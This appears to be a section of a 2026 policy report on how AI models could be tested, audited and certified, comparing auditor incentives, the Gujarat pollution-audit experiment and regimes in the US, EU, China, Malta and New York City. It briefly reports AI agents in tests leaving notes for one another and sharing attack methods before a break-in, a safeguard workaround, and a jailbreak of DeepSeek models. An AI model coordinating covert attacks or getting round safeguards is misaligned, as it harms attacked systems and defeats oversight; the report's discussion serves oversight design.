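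A test would need to meet several conditions before a regulator could set a pass mark for it. Two laboratories should get the same result from it, and its scores should predict something closer to real harm, such as the outcome of a trial with human volunteers. The best models should not already score near the top. The questions should be secret, which is why Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 private. Some hacking tests might meet these conditions soon, but tests of honesty do not, because nobody can yet be sure that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

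Under President Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards for a classified hacking benchmark and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside experts able to catch errors. It proposes having the standards assessed by research centres that already do classified work for the government. A few outside engineers with security clearances could have spotted the get_annotation mistake without making any of the questions public.

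Any test in the rules should have an expiry date. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, and at the current pace a set of tasks with eightfold headroom would last 11 months, so a yearly review seems about right. Congress could write the duty to test into the statute and let the regulator maintain the list of tests. Each test would lapse unless officials showed that it still works. Agencies are slow to withdraw their own rules, and with automatic expiry a bad test would lapse even if the agency did nothing.

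This arrangement would leave a gap for deception and loss of control, where no current test is good enough to justify a pass mark. The regulator would sometimes have worrying evidence but no agreed result that triggered a response. It could require precautions that are easy to reverse, such as releasing the model to a small group first, while testers investigated what the evidence meant. Some of those delays would prove unnecessary, and developers would be right to complain about them, but delaying a safe model by a few weeks does less harm than releasing a dangerous one to the public.

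## Who would do the testing, and who would check the testers?

Government staff could test AI models, working either in their own offices or based at the companies. Private firms with a government licence could do the testing instead. Or developers could keep testing their own models while outsiders review the results, which is roughly what happens now.

| | Expertise | Access | Cost | Conflict of interest |
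|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Strong on classified threats, but government pay is low | Whatever the law compels or the company offers | Tens of millions of dollars a year, from taxpayers | Political pressure |
| Government evaluators inside companies | The same, plus knowledge of how the company works | Better than any other outsider's | Permanent staff at every company | Closeness to people who may become their employers |
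| Licensed private verifiers | Can match industry salaries, but few exist | Depends on the law and the contract | From about $300,000 an audit, usually charged to the company | Fear of losing the client |
| Self-testing with outside review | The best, since developers know their own models | Complete for the company, partial for the reviewer | Cheapest for the public | The company judges its own product |

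### CAISI's budget and independence

CAISI is the obvious government tester, but it is very small. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff and a budget of more than $900 million in 2024 to oversee 94 power reactors and other users of nuclear material.

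The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in May 2026 that everything the government had asked CAISI to do would cost up to $84 million. That included $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations. A regulator that also had to decide which models companies could release would need more. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

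More money would not make the centre independent. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific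 questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice because the centre no longer publishes its results. Congress could make such changes easier to spot, at little expense, by requiring publication.

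In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that private auditors should do most of the work, partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. They also doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with new models. The government would set minimum standards, approve the auditors and punish negligent ones. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from this plan, but the events of 2026 support their worry about concentrated power.

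### Evaluators inside the company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, where they can walk around, read the logs and talk to the operators on any day. The SAFE AI Act would create a similar arrangement at AI companies.

The main advantage of a resident evaluator is that they can see more than the model the company submits. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company's best-known product is well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company. A developer may have dozens of versions in use, including research models with fewer safeguards and internal tools with wider permissions. An evaluator who works on site is more likely to hear about them.

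Evaluators may come to see things as the company they oversee does. A review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, and an AI regulator could do the same. It could also make evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they had overseen. But a long wait would discourage applicants, because the companies pay far more than the government.

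### Why auditors go easy on paying clients

If a company chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one next year, an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the contract. Other companies will also hear about the report, so an auditor can win business by becoming known as lenient, even if nobody offers a bribe.

Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million in 2000 from the energy company Enron, whose accounts it audited. More than half of that was for work other than auditing. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but let the companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no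 reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

AI evaluators also depend on companies for access. A non-profit that takes no fee may still worry that it will lose early access to the next model if it publishes a critical report. Accountancy rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that specialises in frontier AI would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few companies to audit.

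### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many plants with high potential for pollution must send the regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, although auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for a false report. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then around $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

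The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
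3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

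Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in chimney smoke), but the engineers found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

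The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The size of this fall is less certain than the drop in false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

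The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants that exceeded it only slightly. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants just above the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%, so they had little to fear from an honest audit. An honest audit of an AI company would likewise change little unless a bad result had consequences.

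Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the work if no one repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned at random. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for its effect. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they warned that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

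The lesson applies only partly to AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and a second engineer could remeasure a chimney. A regulator could similarly repeat a sample of a verifier's hacking tests and compare the scores. But it could not check by measurement whether a verifier was right to call a company's remaining risk low. At best, it could give a second verifier the same evidence and see whether the two agreed.

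### Anthropic's rules on evaluators

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would bar outside evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. The evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question the company. They would then publish a review of whether the report's reasoning was sound, whether the redactions were justified and whether they disagreed with its assessment of the level of risk. They would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish almost anything, including complaints about how the company had treated them.

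The developer would normally choose its own evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies may look for the least demanding one, and it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to developers, especially when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund.

The Gujarat experiment supports assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a pooled fund, and it is a good reason to make both compulsory. If they were optional, the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to keep choosing and paying their own evaluators.

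The case for ratings is weaker. The Gujarat researchers scored auditors against repeat measurements, whereas Anthropic's example of a rating criterion is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning. A well-argued review could earn a high rating and still be wrong. The framework's most important omission is routine checks of evaluators' work. Under the framework, though, the government should become able to carry out full evaluations itself, and officials could then repeat a sample of the private evaluators' tests.

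The experiment did not test publication rights, because the auditors reported only to the plant and the regulator. The case for those rights rests on separate evidence, such as Anthropic's redaction of METR's October assessment.

### What the 737 MAX shows about self-testing

Developers still do most AI testing themselves, and outside review is uneven. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Developers could influence the timing and scope of reviews with deeper access, as well as what became public, and some did not name their evaluators. Better examples included METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's systems.

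Aviation has more experience of letting companies check themselves. American law has allowed the FAA to delegate some of its work since the agency's founding in 1958, because the agency has never had enough engineers to inspect every part of every aircraft. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at each manufacturer, who answered to the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that instead authorised whole units within companies. The manufacturer picked the unit's members and paid their salaries, but they acted for the FAA when they approved a test or a design. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff supervised Boeing's unit, which had about 1,500 members.

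Letting a manufacturer's own engineers certify its products can work well for familiar parts. A Boeing engineer who has spent 20 years on seat fittings probably knows more about them than any official. But the 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as it had first told the FAA. The officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about the change. In both crashes that followed, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software.

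In 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had not been involved enough to assess MCAS properly. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about safety concerns and failed to pass them on. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer appoints to this role, and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

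The FAA was supposed to delegate routine matters and concentrate on new and critical ones. An AI regulator would struggle to do the same because so little about a frontier model is routine. It could let a company's staff run a fixed set of tests and then repeat some of them itself. But if it also let them decide whether a new ability was dangerous, it would rely on the company to answer the questions that officials understood least.

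### Illinois, AVERI and Fathom

State law has already created some demand for outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires a third-party audit every year. It also makes transparency compulsory, as do the laws of California and New York, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers that requirement the right place to start. The auditors will have no widely accepted criteria for what makes a frontier developer safe, so the easiest thing for them to check will be whether a company kept its own promises.

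Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants audits to go much deeper. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, because he believes AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank working out how to make outside audits effective and universal.

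In AVERI's paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. The table gives their January estimates of cost and readiness, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks | One system, with its safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
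| 2. Moderate | Months | Several systems, internal records and staff across the company | Problems outside the sample, or skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Every model, major decision and large training run | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, including the computer hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

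Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's ten-day review of Mythos 5.1 was close to level 1. Such a review can uncover an obvious danger, but the reviewers must trust much of what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors would confirm that the model they tested was the one customers were using, and would repeat some of the company's own tests.

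Money should not be the main obstacle. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, a $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.1% of that budget. The estimate for the two highest levels assumes methods that do not exist yet, such as reliable records of how every chip in a data centre has been used.

Fathom, another American non-profit, has promoted independent verification organizations. The government would decide what level of safety it wanted and license several private bodies to check for it. Each body could use its own methods, and developers would choose which body to use. Fathom argues that competition would produce better and cheaper tests than a single agency could, and that private bodies could adopt new methods without waiting for new regulations. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the verifiers would have been only partly independent of the White House, because any that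 found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to report it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who would have decided what to do.

Gujarat's auditors also competed, and they produced cheap, false reports because plant operators cared more about passing than about accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this was not enough to prevent false reports. Fathom's proposal would be safer if the regulator assigned the verifiers. Verifiers could still compete to develop better tests, and the regulator could give more assignments to those whose results held up when the tests were repeated.

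Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest an AI version of the accounting oversight board, which could write auditing standards, certify auditors, examine their work and withdraw certification from bad ones. It would need its own technical staff, so even a mostly private system would require a capable public body.

### Who is qualified today

No single organisation can yet do all the testing and auditing. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can test for dangerous capabilities. METR has reviewed companies' risk reports and had access to unreleased information, and Apollo Research specialises in tests for deception. Ordinary security firms can already check how easily an intruder could steal a model's weights. Accounting firms know how to examine confidential records but have much less experience testing AI models. Brundage and colleagues therefore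 expect a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for their combined findings.

Many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but letting other auditors take part if they disclose their holdings. That is a reasonable compromise while the profession is small, though a specialist's shares could still influence a finding that the lead auditor is not expert enough to question. The shortage is urgent because the White House wants frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

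## What has happened where governments already test or certify AI?

American AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and a few governments already have their own checks on AI. China tests chatbots before the public can use them, the European Union has extended its product-safety rules to AI but delayed most of them, and New York City requires audits of hiring software. Malta certifies AI systems if their makers apply.

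| Place | What is checked | Who checks | Legal force | Known numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier models' hacking ability | Federal officials | Voluntary, though the government has suspended models under export-control law | Models from three companies by August 2026 |
| European Union | AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring | Usually the maker | Compulsory from December 2027 at the earliest | None required yet |
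| China | Generative AI services open to the public | The provider or a firm it hires, then officials | Compulsory before launch | 346 services filed by March 2025 |
| Malta | Systems whose makers apply | Approved private auditors, then a national authority | Voluntary | No clear public count |
| New York City | Software that screens job applicants | An outside auditor hired by the employer or the software's seller | Compulsory, with small fines | Audits posted by 18 of 391 employers |

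### The United States: voluntary review, with export controls in reserve

President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, sets up a review of AI models for hacking risks only. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a model that crosses the National Security Agency's classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for who qualifies as a partner.

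The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short.

The White House presented the detailed rules to a group of companies on 4 August but did not publish them. An official told Axios that unclassified information was not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports some of their contents, based on accounts from people familiar with them. The review covers closed models that are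 "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, which is too late to catch dangers during development. OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and sharing partial methods of attack. The rules reportedly limit employees' access to a model while officials review it, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

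### Which releases did the government hold back?

In August, ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record for that summer contains two interventions, only one of which delayed a release.

The first was the suspension of Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply. This was a recall, since customers were already using the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no specific reasons in its letter. Officials had described a way around the safeguards, which was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said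 that other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but officials have not published evidence that would let outsiders judge its account.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

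The second intervention involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company first released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. It released the model widely on 9 July. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

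Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, but there is no report that they delayed its release. OpenAI, rather than the government, decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns.

ARI was therefore right that the criteria were unspecified, but the public record does not support its word "regularly". Officials may have held back other models in private, and a company negotiating with them would have little reason to announce it.

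The order's ban on compulsory licensing did not prevent either intervention, because it applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, intact. The review is voluntary on paper, but companies know that the government can restrict a model it objects to. OpenAI received its "request" while Anthropic's models were still restricted, so it had good reason to agree. Anthropic has since promised to give its frontier models to the government before release.

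The effect on safety is harder to judge. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. The government still suspended the model when it learned of a weakness, so the earlier testing had not settled how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall. A source told Axios that an agreed severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. Anthropic began working on such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the controls were lifted.

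### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
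2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, although it mentions that laws might eventually be sensible. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further that month by pledging to give outside evaluators access from within their companies.

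The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's SI Force on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is less firm: the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January.

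 There is no penalty for missing any of these dates, and no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The company will write those standards itself, so, as in Illinois, an audit may show only that the company kept its own promises. There is also no agreed test of who is qualified to audit, though California may eventually help. In September it passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

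The SI Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and that one of them is building a reporting system. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The threat is somewhat credible after June, but a company cannot look up what it must report, how soon, or what will happen if it fails to.

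### The European Union: product law without finished standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends the approach behind the CE mark, found on products such as routers, to AI. It classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts and many medical devices. The second covers a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control.

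Suppose a company in Munich sells software that ranks job applicants. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the company will have to identify and reduce the risks to applicants, examine its training data for bias, and keep technical records. The software will have to log its operation, allow a person to overrule it, and be suitably accurate and secure. The company will then carry out its own conformity assessment, much as a router maker does, by checking its quality controls and paperwork against the Act. It won't need an outsider to examine the software before it goes on sale, but it will have to register the software in an EU database.

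A company selling facial recognition software needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, if it has not fully applied the official European standards. A medical device containing AI goes through the usual procedure for medical devices, which often involves a notified body too. Any maker that substantially changes a high-risk system must assess it again, unless it planned the change and documented it in the first assessment.

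Legal scholars criticised this approach early. Lilian Edwards (2022), in *Regulating AI in Europe*, argued that AI differs from a product finished in a factory because several organisations shape it and its effects depend on where people use it. An American developer might train a model, the Munich company might turn it into hiring software, and a Spanish hospital might use it with settings the company did not anticipate. The Act places most duties on the Munich company, which may know little about the model's training or the hospital's applicants.

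Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, had a different worry, about the private bodies that write technical standards under EU product law. A maker that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Standards bodies are good at specifying the strength of a cable, but they have little experience of deciding how much bias in hiring software is acceptable, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

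These criticisms are weaker for narrow systems. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays has a stated purpose, and a hospital can compare its answers with later diagnoses. The criticisms are strongest for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's first draft, published in 2021, hardly mentioned. That draft sorted systems by intended purpose, and ChatGPT did not have one, so legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

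That chapter is closer to supervision than to product certification. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not need a conformity assessment, a CE mark or anyone's permission to release the model. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model. American supporters of product certification therefore cannot cite the EU as a precedent for frontier models.

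The high-risk rules have taken longer. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Without the standards, the Munich company would have had to guess what "suitably accurate" meant and defend its guess to an inspector. Several member states were also late in naming the authorities responsible for inspections.

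The EU responded by postponing the rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for listed uses, such as hiring, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect less than a week before the first set of duties would have begun.

As a result, nobody has yet had to complete a high-risk conformity assessment under the Act, and there is no evidence on whether such assessments make AI safer. The EU allowed two years between passing the law and applying these duties, and still was not ready despite decades of experience with product standards. That makes the SAFE AI Act's 18 months for harder standards on frontier models look optimistic.

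### China: pass marks and hundreds of filings

China has the most extensive system. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. Chinese law calls the process filing, but it works much like licensing because companies cannot open a service to the public until officials accept the filing.

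The test procedure comes from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a national standards committee published in February 2024. The company can run the tests itself or hire another firm. It first samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful by Chinese standards. It then has to meet these marks:

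| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People review the training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Software reviews the training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model answers questions on 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model faces questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model faces questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

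The 31 risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discriminating by ethnicity or sex, stealing trade secrets and invading privacy. The company writes its own questions, following rules on how many must cover each risk, and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there question the model themselves before passing the application to the national office.

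The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question. Many of the questions the chatbot must answer are about Chinese politics, history and culture, so it can't avoid those subjects altogether.

Officials are less open about their own part in the testing. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, a Financial Times report from July 2024, quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model failed the first time without a clear explanation. Although the pass marks were published, the company had to guess what officials wanted. It asked its competitors what to change and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

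Companies have nevertheless filed in large numbers. The regulator counted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Services built on a model that has already completed the process usually need only a simpler local registration, and another 105 had registered that way by the end of 2024. The regulator publishes the successful applications but not the number it rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

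It also looks for services that skip the process. It said that the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including some that had not filed. That is about ten times the number of services that had filed by then, although many of the 3,500 were small apps and mini-programs.

The system has not stopped China from building an AI industry, which is evidence against the claim that any check before release would prevent one. But China's experience makes licensing in general look better than it should, because the Chinese tests are fairly easy to repeat and do not try to measure rare disasters. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It can also pass after answering 15 of 300 questions it should refuse, which would be far too many if the questions were about making a pathogen.

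The 2024 document tells developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which CAISI published in September 2025, suggests what the filing process leaves out. DeepSeek's chatbot is subject to the filing rule because it is open to the Chinese public. Using a common method of getting round safeguards, CAISI got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI works for a rival government, and it tested downloaded weights without the filters on DeepSeek's own service, but the gap is too large for these facts to explain fully. The filing rule also does not cover models that a company only develops internally.

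### Malta: a certificate few companies needed

Malta created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority in 2018 to certify blockchain systems. In 2019 it extended the scheme to AI and promoted it as the world's first national AI certification programme.

An applicant describes what its system does and hires an auditor from the authority's approved list. The auditor checks whether the system works as described and meets the authority's requirements, which for AI include ethical ones. The applicant must also keep a secure record of the system's activity and appoint a technical administrator who can step in if something goes wrong. If the audit is satisfactory, the authority issues a certificate for a limited period.

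On paper, this is one of the more careful designs. It certifies a system for a stated purpose, uses outside experts approved by a public body, and produces records that investigators can examine after an accident. The authority later added a sandbox programme that lets small firms work towards the requirements in stages.

Public records do not show clearly how many AI systems have completed full certification in Malta. The number is probably small, since an authority promoting a voluntary mark would want to advertise a long list of holders. Companies had little to gain from a certificate, because they could sell the same system in Malta without one and customers elsewhere had rarely heard of it. Scherer's 2016 proposal would have given certified companies lighter liability as an incentive, whereas Malta relied mainly on reputation. The Maltese case is too small and poorly documented to show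 whether the audits were any good.

### New York City: an audit with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

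The auditor's main calculation is simple. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the selection rates are 40% and 24%. The impact ratio for women is the second rate divided by the first:

24% ÷ 40% = 0.6

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark. An employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the posted ratio may give a rejected applicant useful evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

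In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports on hiring tools from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices about the tools from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or largely determines the decision. An employer can argue that it is exempt if its recruiter glances at the software's ranking but makes the final choice. Outsiders cannot check, because employers do not have to explain why they have posted nothing. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", since an employer that has posted no audit could be either obeying the law or evading it.

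For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the system. They found that the law had not clearly defined which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software sellers and employers had settled these questions among themselves. Employers often depended on the seller for the data, and an audit could combine data from many employers, so a tool might look fair on average while producing biased results at one company.

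A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcement had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Few complaints are to be expected, because rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about the tools went to the wrong place.

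The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared to break the law. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. This comparison is the most useful official finding from any of the five places. The department had the legal power to act but had not looked hard enough. Fines of no more than $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones gave large employers little reason to worry, though the fines can accumulate daily.

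### Uptake, standards and enforcement

Companies took part where they could not sell without passing, or where they feared losing a product. China has hundreds of filings because a public chatbot cannot legally launch without one. The American review is voluntary, but the leading developers joined it with the recent suspension of Fable 5 in mind. New York made audits compulsory, but few employers posted them. Whether participation was legally required therefore mattered less than whether companies expected consequences for staying out.

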